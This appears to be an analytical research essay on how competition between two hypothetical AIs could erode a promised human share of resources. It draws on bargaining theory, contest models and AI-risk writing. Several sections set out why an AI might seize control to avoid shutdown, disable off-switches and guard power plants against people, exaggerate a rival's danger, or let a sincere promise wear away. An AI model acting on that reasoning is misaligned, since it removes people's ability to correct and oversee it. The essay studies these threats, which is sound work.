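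This is a preventive attack. Fearon argues that it happens because B cannot commit now to how it will act once it is stronger, and that B's growth alone does not explain it. The attack also depends on the size of the shift in power. If B's later chance of winning were 0.6 or less, B could leave A enough of the second unit to make waiting worthwhile. A slow shift may therefore allow A and B to keep adjusting their settlement, whereas a jump from 0.2 to 0.9 does not. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism underlies both preventive wars and the pre-emptive attacks that a first-strike advantage encourages.

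Speed could make this problem especially serious for AIs. If self-improvement doubled B's capability every two weeks, A might have only a few weeks to act after noticing the danger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an online post, applies Fearon's argument to human governments and claims that commitment problems create a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. Israel acted on this kind of reasoning in 1981, when it bombed an Iraqi reactor to keep Iraq from getting nuclear weapons.

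### Humans as the declining side

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a conflict between humans and AIs of roughly human ability, and expects both of Fearon's problems to be unusually severe. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test cannot be converted into its chance of winning a war, and there has been no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from. People who think of AI as a tool may put their own chance of victory close to 100 per cent and so reject any offer an AI could reasonably make.

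Humans would also be in A's position in the example, because they would expect the AIs to keep getting stronger. Goldstein gives several reasons to expect this: more data and computing power have improved AI systems fairly predictably, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AIs may start to improve themselves. He adds that some of the most important things to bargain over would change the balance of power. An AI becomes a little stronger if humans let it improve itself a little, and weaker if it accepts an off-switch. A compromise on either question only makes the shift smaller, and whoever gains from it is then in a better position to demand more.

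If a war starts, the two sides may find it hard to limit. Human enemies have sometimes spared each other's cities or stopped at a river, partly because each could see the other showing similar restraint. Goldstein worries that AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory for humans to spare in return. Data centres may be inside human cities, so people could not attack the AIs without killing other people. One of his suggestions is to give AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that a conflict could stop at a border.

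Goldstein deliberately leaves out superintelligence. He compares war with a vastly stronger AI to people stepping on ant-hills, where there is no bargaining to explain. That limits how well his paper applies to a war between A and humans, but not to one between A and B, who are equals. A and B could probably judge each other's strength more easily than humans could, and they could agree not to attack each other's data centres. But they could do this without agreeing to spare human cities, since only an AI that cares about humans would lose much if those cities were destroyed.

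### Adding a third party

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) starts with one AI and one human authority. The AI earns a unit of reward at each step and values each step's reward slightly less than the one before. Humans might shut it down at any step. It can instead seize control, which always works in this model and permanently removes the risk of shutdown. If it does, it loses the first step's reward and whatever it uses up in the conflict.

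In one of Saklakov's examples, the AI values each step at 99 per cent of the previous one, and the risk of shutdown is 1 per cent per step. Cooperating is then worth about 50 units of reward. Seizing control is worth 99 minus the AI's losses in the conflict, so it is the better choice if those losses are below about 49. If humans would never shut the AI down, cooperating would be worth 100, which is more than seizing control even if the AI lost nothing in the conflict. The AI in this example has no other reason to attack, so the humans' readiness to shut it down creates the motive they want an off-switch to guard against.

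Saklakov argues that peace is stable only if the AI would lose by seizing control. If it would gain or break even, humans will shut it down first. The result assumes that each side knows the other's incentives. It might not hold if a takeover could fail, because the AI would then have more to lose.

Saklakov conjectures, but does not prove, that if even one of several AIs would gain or lose nothing by seizing power, it could destabilise the whole system and draw the others into conflict. The paper also suggests that one of two misaligned AIs might attack humans first to get ahead of the other.

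A small extension of the one-AI example gives that suggestion some support, but only under certain conditions. If A faces the same 1 per cent risk from humans, and B also has a 1 per cent chance per step of destroying A, cooperating with humans is now worth only about 34 to A.

- If seizing what humans control would also make A safe from B, the takeover is still worth 99 minus its cost. A would accept a cost of up to about 65, compared with 49 when it had no rival.
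- If the takeover would leave the danger from B unchanged, it is worth only about 49 minus its cost. A would accept a cost of no more than about 16.

B's presence therefore makes A more dangerous to humans if what A can take from them would help it against B, and less dangerous if it would not. Power plants and chip factories probably would help. These numbers are for an AI that does not care about people. One that did would also weigh the harm to them, and might refuse to take anything from them however much it stood to gain.

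A third AI can also discourage a preventive attack. In the two-period example, A attacked B because each side lost only 0.1 from fighting. If another AI, C, was waiting to exploit whichever of them the war exhausted, the loss from fighting might rise to 0.3. Attacking would then be worth 1.3 to A, and waiting could be worth as much as 1.4, because B would also be more reluctant to fight later and would have to leave A more. Peace becomes possible again once the loss from fighting reaches 0.25 for each side. C could also make things worse by joining the attack on B in return for a share of what B had.

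### Would superintelligences know better than to fight?

Even AIs far cleverer than humans might not foresee and avoid all this. Better judgement could prevent some wars, since some do seem to start because both sides expect to win. Fearon gives an example in which two states can divide $100 peacefully or pay $20 each to fight for all of it. If both know that their chances are even, war is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If both are certain of victory, each thinks war is worth $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them. No deal is possible once their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 140 per cent.

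Superintelligences should be less prone to this. In theory, rational agents with the same information reach the same estimate, so two AIs that shared everything they knew could not both expect to win. But they might not be able to share everything. If B's strength lies in a flaw it has found in A's software, B can prove its strength only by revealing the flaw, which A will then repair. B may prefer to keep the flaw secret and let A underestimate B's strength. Greater intelligence would help A guess that such secrets exist, but A still wouldn't know which ones B has.

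Commitment problems would remain even if the AIs had no secrets from each other. In the two-period example, A and B know every probability and what each would lose by fighting, and A attacks anyway. Better information can even cause a war. Suppose neither AI knows whether B will grow, and both put the chance at one in four. B could offer A the whole of the first unit, and they could divide the second in proportion to their strength then. A would expect 0.1 of the second unit if B grew and 0.8 if it did not, for an average total of about 1.6, compared with 1.5 from attacking. B would also do better than by fighting. If both then learned from a better forecast that B was certain to grow, the most A could get by waiting would fall to 1.2, and it would attack.

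If A could verify that B would keep its promise even after B no longer had to, A could accept 0.6 of the later unit and leave B alone. But verifying B's future conduct is harder than accurately measuring its strength. Jervis notes that governments cannot bind their successors, however sincerely they want peace, because leaders and values change. An AI might be able to fix its own goals more firmly than a government can. But if B keeps improving itself, A has to trust every later version of B, including versions that B does not yet know how to build.

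## Why would a cooperative AI take resources to defend itself?

If A cannot rely on later versions of B to keep a promise, it can try to become strong enough not to need one. That takes factories, power plants and land, and A may need some of the land it has promised to humans.

Writers on AI risk have long expected AIs to gather resources because, as the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of them. An AI that wants to prove theorems can prove more with more computers, so it has a reason to take the whole Earth even if nobody else wants it. A, by contrast, would be content with a modest industry if it were alone. It takes more only because B might overpower it, which is what "defensive acquisition" means.

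Suppose some people live in a desert that would be a good place for solar farms. The theorem-prover wants the desert whether or not B exists. A wants it only to keep up with B or to stop B from building there, and it could want to stop B even if it had no use for the power itself. Suppose A and B each have a strength of 100, and the desert adds 10 to whichever takes it. If B takes it, A has 100 against B's 110. If A takes it first, A has 110 against B's 100. The people who live there could lose their land because of the rivalry between A and B, much as Poland did because of the rivalry between its neighbours.

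The two motives overlap somewhat, since Omohundro also expected AIs to protect themselves. But good evidence that B is harmless would remove most of A's reason to take the desert, while leaving the theorem-prover's reason unchanged.

### Falling behind a rival that gives nothing away

Suppose A and B start out equal, and an AI that reinvests all its output doubles its capacity every year. B reinvests everything. A gives 10 per cent of its output to humans, so it grows at 90 per cent of B's rate. After ten years B has doubled ten times and A nine times, so A is half B's size. After 50 years A is five doublings behind and only 3 per cent of B's size. If A gives humans 1 per cent instead, it is half a doubling behind after 50 years and 71 per cent of B's size.

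In general, if A gives away a fraction s of its output while B doubles D times, A's size relative to B's is **2^(−sD)**.

| A gives humans | After 10 doublings | After 20 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 87% | 71% |
| 5% | 71% | 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 50% | 25% | 3% |

(This assumes continuous growth. If both AIs reinvested only once a year, an A that gave 10 per cent would be at 60 per cent after ten years and 8 per cent after 50. At 1 per cent it would be at 78 per cent after 50.)

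How far an AI falls behind by giving away resources depends on the number of doublings rather than the number of years. An AI whose industry doubled every month would lose half its relative size in ten months by giving away a tenth of its output. But the doublings can't continue forever. Humanity uses very roughly 20 trillion watts. From there, it would take about 13 doublings to capture all the sunlight that reaches the Earth and about 44 to capture the Sun's whole output. If A gave away 10 per cent throughout, it would be about 40 per cent of B's size by the first point and 5 per cent by the second.

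Whether 5 per cent is enough depends on the offence-defence balance. A can safely give away a tenth of its output for ten doublings if it can hold off a rival only twice its size, and for about 46 doublings, more than the Sun allows, if it can hold off a rival 25 times its size.

The form of the gift also matters. Suppose A gives humans a fixed amount each year, equal to 10 per cent of its initial output. A's output soon far exceeds the gift, and A never falls below 90 per cent of B's size. A therefore gives up much less by promising humans a particular planet than by promising them a percentage of everything, although the planet would be a shrinking fraction of the whole.

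### Spending to win

A and B might also compete for something that only one of them can have, such as control of the world's chip production. Economists often model this kind of competition as a Tullock contest. Each rival chooses how much to spend, its chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and nobody gets their money back.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and B spends 25. A can expect a net gain of about 19 if it spends 10, 25 if it spends 25, and 17 if it spends 50. A's best reply to 25 is also 25, so two equal rivals settle there, together spending half the value of the prize. If they had split the prize evenly without a contest, each would have gained 50 instead of 25.

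With n equal rivals, each spends (n − 1)/n² of the prize, and together they spend (n − 1)/n of it.

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend | Each expects to gain | Each would get by sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |

As the number of rivals grows, each uses fewer resources, but the total they use rises. The total matters most to humans, because all of those resources have to be taken from other uses.

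A could take some of the resources it needs from humans. Suppose B spends 25, A has only 20 to spend, and humans hold another 5. Seizing the 5 would raise A's chance of winning from 44 to 50 per cent, which is worth 5.6 to A, only slightly more than the humans lose. An AI that didn't care about people would take the 5, while one that gave their losses a little more weight than its own gains would not. The contest with B therefore gives A a reason to take humans' resources that it would not otherwise have, but it doesn't force a cooperative AI to do so.

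The model probably exaggerates the waste in some cases. It assumes that the whole prize is contested, so A cannot defend a part it already holds with only a few resources. But the model also treats losing as no worse than missing the prize. If losing meant that A might not survive, A would want to spend more.

### Copying the rival

A could avoid falling behind by reinvesting everything, as B does, and giving humans their share after the race ends. This leaves aside whether the delay might weaken its promise to share.

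This is an example of *strategy-stealing*. The name comes from a mathematical argument about games in which an extra move can never hurt. If the second player had a winning strategy in such a game, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy to win. Both players can't win, so the second player cannot have a winning strategy. Paul Christiano applied the idea to AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He assumes that whatever an unaligned AI could do to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could do something analogous and gain a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning influence they can later use for any purpose.

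If this is right, good values don't put A at a disadvantage. A should finish level with B if it starts level, and the two will differ only in how they use what they gain. But until then A has to behave much as B does. If B's best strategy is to strip a continent for materials, A's best strategy is probably to do the same, which would harm the people who live there despite A's good values.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai doubts that humans could copy an AI's strategy so easily, since they may not understand a subtle strategy well enough. An AI that defers to its users will also carry out their mistakes, which a rival can exploit. Christiano replies that he imagines users asking their AI to acquire influence for them and keep them in control, rather than ordering it to start a car company because they have heard such companies are profitable. He does share a related worry that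 people will hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

Dai's objection applies mainly to AIs that take instructions. A no longer takes instructions, and it is as clever as B, so it can probably understand whatever B is doing. But A may not be willing to act the same way.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, collected reasons why copying might fail in a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?* Applied to A and B, they include the following:

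- A may refuse to lie, cheat or steal.
- The most effective strategy may involve suffering or tyranny, which A counts as a loss and B does not.
- A may take care that its successors share its values, while B saves the effort because it doesn't mind what its successors want.
- B's values may be easier to spread by persuasion.
- B may act without stopping to reflect, and gain time even if it is making a mistake by its own standards.
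- A may have vulnerable humans to protect.
- B may want power for its own sake.

Several of these are handicaps only against certain rivals. B might also have scruples, or successors it cares about, which would make the two even again. The last two items are harder to deal with.

### The burden of protecting humans

A can keep copies of itself in a hundred places and survive losing 99 of them, while a person has no backup and needs air, food and a narrow range of temperatures to live.

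Suppose a cooperative AI, A, and its rival, B, each have a strength of 100, but A has to keep 20 around the human population to guard it against B. That leaves A with 80 for any other conflict. In a Tullock contest, where each side's chance of winning is its share of the total strength committed, A's chance would fall from 50 to 44 per cent. A would need a total strength of 120 to match B again. A's concern for humans therefore gives it a further reason to expand, and it may have to take some of the resources from the people it is protecting.

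A might reduce the burden by moving people somewhere easier to defend, or by restricting where they could go. Either would make people safer from B but give A more control over their lives than many would accept. An AI that cared only about keeping humans alive would probably see no problem with this.

### Rivals that want power for its own sake

Carlsmith is most worried about power-maximising rivals, which value growth and control for their own sake. He calls them "locusts", although he says later in the talk that he regrets the word.

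He compares such a rival with an AI that wants to make paperclips, which gathers resources because it has a use for them. If A and the paperclip-maker are both burning fuel to outrun each other, both are losing something they want, and both would gain from agreeing to slow down. But if B simply wants to expand, it might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. A would never want to do that, and has nothing to offer B in return for stopping, because B likes burning and expanding. Arms control runs into the same problem if B enjoys having weapons.

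The Tullock contest illustrates how much A could lose from this. Suppose the prize is again worth 100, but B likes weapons enough that each unit it spends feels like a loss of only half a unit. B now spends about 44 and A about 22. A's chance of winning drops to a third, and its expected gain drops from 25 to 11. B would still accept an even split of the prize, because the split is worth 50 to it and fighting is worth only about 44. If B liked weapons so much that they felt free, it would spend everything it had, and no agreement to spend less would appeal to it. If B spent 100 or more, A's best response in this model would be to spend nothing.

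If A gave up in a real conflict, it might be destroyed and humans might lose their share. To avoid this, A would have to arm for as long as it could or prevent such a rival from arising.

Carlsmith admits that he is cheating a little by searching all possible values for the ones that beat his own. Nobody is likely to make B a power-maximiser on purpose. But he thinks there is some pressure in that direction. An AI that comes to value growth slightly for its own sake may grow slightly faster than one that does not, and the difference could add up over many generations.

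### The race to expand into space

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) works out how far this kind of selection could go. He imagines a wave of colonists spreading from star to star. A "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star system, and grows a colony that launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty system, so whoever arrives first takes it.

Suppose a colony at the edge of the wave launches 1,000 seeds and one in 500 survives to found a new colony, so the colony has two successors on average. Colonists who left sooner, with only 500 seeds, would average one successor, but it would be further ahead. If anyone does this without dying out, their descendants become the new edge of the wave. The process stops only when colonies at the edge have given up all their spare growth for speed and an average of one seed from each survives, barely enough to replace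 the colony.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. This happens even if no colonist wants it, as long as their values vary or can change, colonies make their own decisions, and the process goes on for long enough. *The Great Filter* describes the same pressure, under which colonists who "travel too slow, linger too long, or choose not to replicate" end up outnumbered. On these assumptions, if A paused at each star to set something aside for humans, it would lose the frontier to others.

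Hanson wrote the paper partly to explain why we see no signs of aliens, and he leaves coordination among colonies for later work. Hanson (2008) says our descendants' behavior will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. If A and B agreed on a border before launching anything, and could enforce it, the race to burn through resources that Hanson describes might never start.

Even a slight lead at the start could be decisive if the two AIs did not agree. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) considers two groups that set out from the same place at the same time. The richer group can send probes to every destination the poorer one has chosen and use its extra resources to make them faster. If each side can see what the other is doing, the richer one gets everything. An AI with 51 per cent of the solar system's resources could therefore beat one with 49 per cent to every galaxy.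 That would give A a very strong motive to take the last few per cent, including any it had promised to humans.

But extra resources stop helping once both sides reach the maximum useful speed for a probe, which is limited by collisions with dust and the need to slow down on arrival. There may also be less hurry than it seems, because a probe sent later can arrive sooner if it is faster. According to Sandberg, on a journey of a billion light-years it is worth waiting a year to go faster by about a billionth of the speed of light. A could therefore spend some time on Earth without losing the distant galaxies, if it used that time to build better probes. The weaker side has more reason to rush, because a secret early launch may be its only chance.

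### How much would a generous AI lose?

Carl Shulman argues that an altruistic civilisation would be almost as competitive as one that only wanted to expand. It could expand first and start creating happy lives only after it had reached the most distant galaxies it could. Each probe would just need a few extra instructions for what to do at the end. A probe already has to carry an AI, navigation data and a huge library of technology, so the instructions might slow it by a trillionth. After ten billion light-years, it would be about a hundredth of a light-year behind.

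Shulman also responds to Hanson's selection argument. Computers can compare redundant copies and correct errors, so a probe's values need not drift as genes do. The expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, so a tiny difference in speed cannot compound forever. And as the reachable galaxies fill up, there is less reason to use resources for speed.

The argument seems sound for an aim that can wait. An AI that wants to create happy people in ten billion years doesn't have to feed anyone until then. But A has promised the Earth to humans who are already alive, and it can't send them in a probe as a line of instructions. Shulman also assumes two separate civilisations with the same head start, whereas A and B share a planet and may fight over it before either can leave.

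A generous AI would also have to hold on to what it claimed. Many people expect this to be easy in space, because attackers have to cross enormous distances. Whoever reached a system first could defend it with a small part of its resources, and an attacker would need far more to take it. Sandberg assumes that claimed resources are safe because a defender could destroy them before an invader benefited from them. He notes that this would not deter an invader with goals other than resources, such as one that only wanted to eliminate the defender.

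Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are that space favours the defender. A commenter on his talk puts the chance that it does at perhaps 80 per cent, and concludes that making no effort to restrain power-maximisers would lose about 20 per cent of the value of the future. This treats the loss as total if attackers have the advantage and negligible otherwise. The commenter also names two dangers that could matter as much. One is a rush to launch probes, which would disadvantage anyone who wanted to think first. The other is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. If vacuum decay can be triggered, an AI with very few resources could do it.

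The 20 per cent figure is an intuition about galaxies, so it is a poor guide to the chances of humans on Earth. Light travels between A and B in a fraction of a second, and neither would have years of warning. Defence could be easy between stars but hopeless between continents. A might then keep most of the universe it claimed but lose Earth, which it had promised to humans.

### Could competition produce values worth having?

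These arguments mostly assume that competition erodes good values. In a talk at a workshop in December 2025, Beren Millidge points out that human values came from competition. People who worked together could defeat people who didn't, so kindness, loyalty and anger at cheats helped our ancestors survive. He thinks AIs competing in large numbers might develop something similar.

He also doesn't think competition has to end with one ruthless type replacing all the others. A great many kinds of plankton coexist, even though they compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere. When one species becomes very common, others benefit from evolving to exploit or resist it, and its advantage shrinks. Similarly, if a power-maximising AI grew too fast, the others might adapt to stop it. B would then have less chance of overpowering A, and A would have less need to take resources in advance.

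Commenters on the talk object that AIs could be loyal to each other without caring about humans. One compares them to companies, which have reputations and keep agreements, and says that a world containing only companies would be dead. Another distinguishes between valuing a friend and finding the friendship useful, because someone who only finds it useful will drop it when it stops being useful. A reply that appears to be Millidge's grants that the cooperation doesn't have to involve humans.

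Millidge also sets conditions for cooperative values to develop. The AIs have to meet repeatedly, remember how others behaved, and have something to gain from trade. They cannot be so clever that they recalculate each time whether to betray a partner. They also need roughly equal power, and A would fall behind B if it kept giving humans a tenth of its output while B gave them nothing.

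## Can a promised human share survive the rivalry?

A's promise of "a share for humans" could mean several things, and its contest with B affects each differently. A might promise people a fixed endowment, such as the Earth and its sunlight. It might promise a fraction of its output every year, or a fraction of whatever it holds when the contest ends. Or it might promise to consult people before doing anything that affects them.

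Giving humans a fraction of its output every year makes A fall behind in a long contest. If A gives away a tenth, it is half B's size after ten doublings. But humans find out within a year if A stops giving, and they keep what they have already received. This promise fails if A falls so far behind that B overpowers it, or if A stops giving in order to prevent that.

A fraction of A's final holdings costs A nothing during the contest, because it can reinvest everything and pay later. But humans get no evidence until the end that A will pay, and by then they may have no way to make it. Suppose that after ten doublings A and B fight for everything, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength. If A has been paying humans a tenth, it has a one-in-three chance, and humans can expect about 3.3 per cent of everything afterwards. If A has paid nothing, it has an even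 chance, and humans can expect 5 per cent if A is sure to pay. They do better by letting A defer only if it is more than two-thirds likely to pay once it has won. (This assumes that an A already in the habit of paying would continue, and it ignores the value of the earlier payments.)

Consulting people slows A down and makes secrecy harder. If A's industry doubles every month and stops for a day each time A asks a question, thirty questions will halve its size relative to B's. A also can't tell billions of people how it plans to defend itself without telling B. The right to be consulted can become worthless even if A keeps its word, because A chooses what to ask and how to explain it, and people may approve plans they don't understand.

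The fixed endowment looks like the safest promise, because it would eventually cost A almost nothing.

### Would a superintelligence spare the sunlight?

The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a "Dyson shell") would give up only that fraction of its energy by leaving a hole for the Earth's sunlight.

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* responds to people who think superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He likens this hope to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77, which is the same fraction of Arnault's roughly $170 billion as Earth's share of the Sun's output. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send it to a stranger unless he wants to. Yudkowsky insists he is making only the narrow point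 that an AI needs some reason to care about what lives on Earth, and the size of the solar system isn't one.

Yudkowsky adds that an AI that did care about humans wouldn't need a large solar system to support them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone alive. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Readers of Yudkowsky replied that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77. Anyone who predicted he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. But he gave it to causes he chose, and an AI with a little generosity might also prefer other causes to humans. Another reader argued that caring a little might not be enough. An AI that would pay a dollar to keep someone alive will do so while air and food cost it nothing, but not once AIs are taking the Earth apart and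 have to manufacture both.

We assume that A cares about humans, so Yudkowsky's argument applies to B. B could take the sunlight without landing on Earth, by building its own collectors between Earth and the Sun. A can leave a hole in its own shell of collectors to let sunlight reach Earth, but it can't promise humans that B will do the same.

The wording of the promise also matters, because an AI that left a hole in its shell and did nothing else could keep its promise and still kill everyone. One reader pointed out that the shell would give off heat, so the Earth might receive about as much infrared radiation as sunlight. On a simple calculation, doubling the incoming energy would raise the Earth's average temperature by roughly 50 degrees Celsius.

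An AI would give up much more by promising to leave the Sun alone than by promising to keep the Earth sunlit. *On Eating the Sun* describes the Sun as a store of mass and energy that could run computers, and notes that computers don't have to use energy quickly. An AI that wanted to make the Sun last might therefore prefer to stop it shining. It could still light the Earth with an artificial sun, which would need to fuse about 280 kilograms of hydrogen a second, compared with about 600 million tonnes a second for the real Sun.

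### Cheap later, expensive now

These figures all describe an AI that already has most of the Sun's energy. A starts with factories, mines and power plants on Earth, and it needs them to build its first collectors in space. If it left the whole Earth to humans on the first day, it would have no industry.

The table shows how the value of the Earth's sunlight changes as A grows. The first column lists doublings from humanity's present energy use, and the others are for the case where A has moved all its industry into space.

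| Doublings | A's energy, compared with the sunlight reaching Earth | Effect of taking Earth's sunlight too |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About a tenth | Around ten times as much energy |
| 13 | About the same | Twice as much |
| 20 | About 100 times | 1 per cent more |
| 44 | Nearly all the Sun's output | 0.000000045 per cent more |

If A's industry doubled every year, A would spend well over a decade very tempted to take the Earth's sunlight. If it doubled every month, the temptation would fall to 1 per cent in 20 months. But during these early doublings, the contest with B is also most open, and a small advantage can grow into a large one.

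Redwood Research thinks slight goodwill towards humans might not be enough if an AI is so impatient that a month's delay would lose it much more than a millionth of what it wants. A rivalry can make even a patient AI act impatiently, because its rival can use any delay to overtake it.

In a reply to Yudkowsky, Matthew Barnett argues that AIs may not find it worthwhile to kill humans for their materials. People would fight back, the attack would break whatever laws and norms existed, and other AIs would learn that the attacker was dangerous, all for raw materials that are abundant elsewhere. Similarly, the United States could easily occupy Costa Rica but would lose more than it gained. Another reader answered that an AI with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone and lose almost nothing, and that having more energy early would let it reach more stars before the expansion of the universe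 carried them out of reach.

Barnett is right that weakness alone doesn't make someone worth attacking, but his comparison works best once A can get its materials away from people. During the first dozen doublings, much of what A could use is beneath land that people occupy.

### How a sincere promise could wear away

A might never decide to break its promise. It could lose sight of it through a series of steps that each seemed reasonable.

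1. **A makes a sincere promise.** It will leave humans all the land outside its existing industrial sites, and will move its industry into space as soon as it can.
2. **B gets ahead.** It covers a desert on its own continent with solar farms, and A calculates that B will be twice its size within a year.
3. **A suspends part of the promise.** It asks to use a desert of its own for two years, and offers to rehouse the people who live there and give the land back afterwards. Most people agree because they are more afraid of B.
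4. **A puts off the return.** B has kept growing, partly because it saw A expand. A says that it will return the desert when it is safe.
5. **A no longer has to return it.** A eventually defeats B or makes peace. By then it doesn't need human workers, and its machines guard the power plants that people could once have shut down.

The fourth step could last indefinitely. Suppose A considers itself safe only when it is 20 per cent stronger than B. If B has the same rule, they can't both consider themselves safe, so at least one of them will always have a reason to wait.

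At the last step A can still give the desert back, and it would want to if it hadn't changed. But it might settle for a smaller concession, such as keeping people only as digital copies, which Redwood Research estimates might use a trillionth of an AI's eventual resources. An AI that had spent decades treating every concession to humans as a military risk might persuade itself that the copies were what it had promised.

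If A could defend itself against an AI twice its size, however, it could leave the desert alone at step three. If the contest ended quickly, A might return the land while people could still insist on it.

### Humans who see it coming

People would probably notice the first suspension and wonder what came next. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin thinks humans would fight back. He doubts that AIs would kill people as a side effect of explosive industrial growth, because an AI would first have to disempower everyone almost instantly. He therefore expects a takeover to end either with relatively few deaths or with extinction.

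Suppose humans have a 40 per cent chance of shutting A down if they try this year. Success is worth 100 to them and failure is worth nothing, but they lose 10 by trying, whether or not they succeed. Trying is then worth 30 on average. If A's promised share is worth 50, waiting is better as long as they think A is more than 60 per cent likely to deliver it.

Before B appears, they might put that chance at 90 per cent. Waiting is worth 45, so they leave A alone. After A takes the desert, they might put it at 50 per cent. Waiting is now worth only 25, so they resist. If their chance of shutting A down will fall to 20 per cent next year, they also have to hurry, because resisting then will be worth only 10 and they will have to wait instead.

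A can do this calculation too, so it has a reason to guard its power plants and disable any remaining off-switches before people use them, even if it still means to give the desert back. But people were relying on those switches to hold A to its promise, so disabling them gives people less reason to expect the share. If A also has to keep a tenth of its strength at home to guard against sabotage, it is weaker against B and needs more land. And if people attack, even an honest A may conclude that they have released it from the agreement.

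B's existence can also discourage humans from resisting A. Suppose that if humans shut A down, B has an even chance of taking everything. Success is now worth only 50 to them, so resisting is worth 10. They do better to accept the loss of the desert and wait, although they only half trust A. The rivalry may then prevent conflict between A and the humans while A takes more and more from them.

That gives A an incentive to exaggerate the danger from B. An honest A wouldn't, but people might not be able to tell an honest warning from a dishonest one.

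### Would an AI keep its word at all?

The discussion so far has assumed that A means what it says, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humans could ever count on this. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers an AI that is indifferent to humans but that they can still shut down. Humans offer to let it become a superintelligence if it agrees to spend a significant fraction of the universe's resources on a future they would consider wonderful.

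Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI would have neither a moral nor a practical reason to give humans the promised share. They think humans keep promises partly because a good reputation was useful to our ancestors. Evolution couldn't easily produce people who were honest only when their reputation was at stake, so we ended up with a general dislike of cheating. They doubt that AI training would produce the same dislike. Even if developers trained an AI to keep deals, they expect it would end up wanting something strange and only distantly related, much as humans evolved to seek energy-rich food and ended up wanting ice cream. They also argue that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word.

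Yudkowsky and Soares then consider a lab that knows a reckless competitor is two months from building a superintelligence that would kill everyone, including the lab's own AI. The lab and its AI both want a deal. Yudkowsky and Soares are willing to suppose that the AI could bind itself to it, but they don't think the humans could tell whether it had done so. The AI might be lying, or wrong about how it would think once it was much smarter.

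They compare the humans to someone buying a used car. If a working car is worth $10,000 to you, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000, you should buy only if you are at least 80 per cent sure that the car works. A clever salesman may be honest with mechanics and sell the broken cars to people who can't tell the difference. Superintelligences might likewise keep their promises to each other but break their promises to humans.

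This also weakens A's motive to become trustworthy. Once A is powerful, it can consider whether the humans would have refused to release an AI that was going to betray them. If they would have released almost any AI to stop B, A didn't need to be honest to be released. So the more desperate humans are to stop B, the less they can use release to reward trustworthiness.

Yudkowsky and Soares think weaker AIs may keep deals, particularly if developers have trained them to talk like honourable humans. But they regard the superintelligence that such an AI becomes as, in effect, a different person. It may not keep the earlier AI's deals, just as most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at four.

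This last point matters even if A is sincere today. B's growth pushes A to improve itself, and each improved version has to decide again whether the promise binds it. A could also delegate to systems that don't share its dislike of taking land. Yudkowsky remarks in his essay on sunlight that a lazy AI might build servants that weren't lazy, because that would take the least effort. A might similarly build a defence system that was willing to take land.

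### Honesty, reputation and early payment

Developers could try to make an AI value promise-keeping for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares's own account of evolution gives this some support, since "keep your promises" is a simpler rule than "keep your promises when someone might find out", and training, like evolution, might arrive at the simpler rule. But if developers reward only the promises they can check, both rules will earn the same rewards, and nobody has tested either rule on a superintelligence.

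Even a scrupulously honest A might be unable to keep its promises if it had promised both to leave people's land alone and to protect them from B. It could also openly ask people to release it from its promise, as it did when it wanted the desert, and frightened people might agree. Honesty would stop A from lying to them about B, which is valuable, but it wouldn't make their share any easier for A to spare.

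Reputation is a second possible protection. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggests that an AI might spare humans because doing so would take few resources and other superintelligences, including any it meets later, might judge it by how it had treated its creators. Another reader objects that humans would be like rocks to a superintelligence, incapable of negotiating, so its treatment of them would be little evidence of how it would treat an equal. The first replies that an AI that feared being helpless one day would still take notice of how humans were treated.

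A's concern for its reputation protects humans best when AIs understand each other poorly. If C can examine A's mind, it can see directly whether A would betray it and doesn't need to infer this from how A treated the humans. Reputation also matters less if A expects the contest to leave a single winner, since the winner won't need any other AI's trust. And if A is honest and only suspends its payments to humans, the other AIs might not disapprove, because they might do the same if B were their rival.

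People could instead try to settle their share before power shifts. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of a chapter by Bostrom, recommends collaborating early, while nobody knows who will benefit most from it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) similarly argues that some deals benefit everyone only while they share the same uncertainty. Those deals could be lost if lasting agreements wait until humanity has had time to reflect, as many people would prefer.

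For example, suppose A and B each have an even chance of winning 100 units of resources, and each values resources by their square root, so each extra unit matters less than the last. Without a deal, each has an expected value of 5. If they agree that the winner will give the loser 10 units, each has an expected value of about 6.3. A could refuse to sign unless the deal also left the Earth to humans, and B might accept because the insurance is worth more to it than the Earth. Once B knows that it will win, it has no selfish reason to sign, because the deal would only reduce what it gets.

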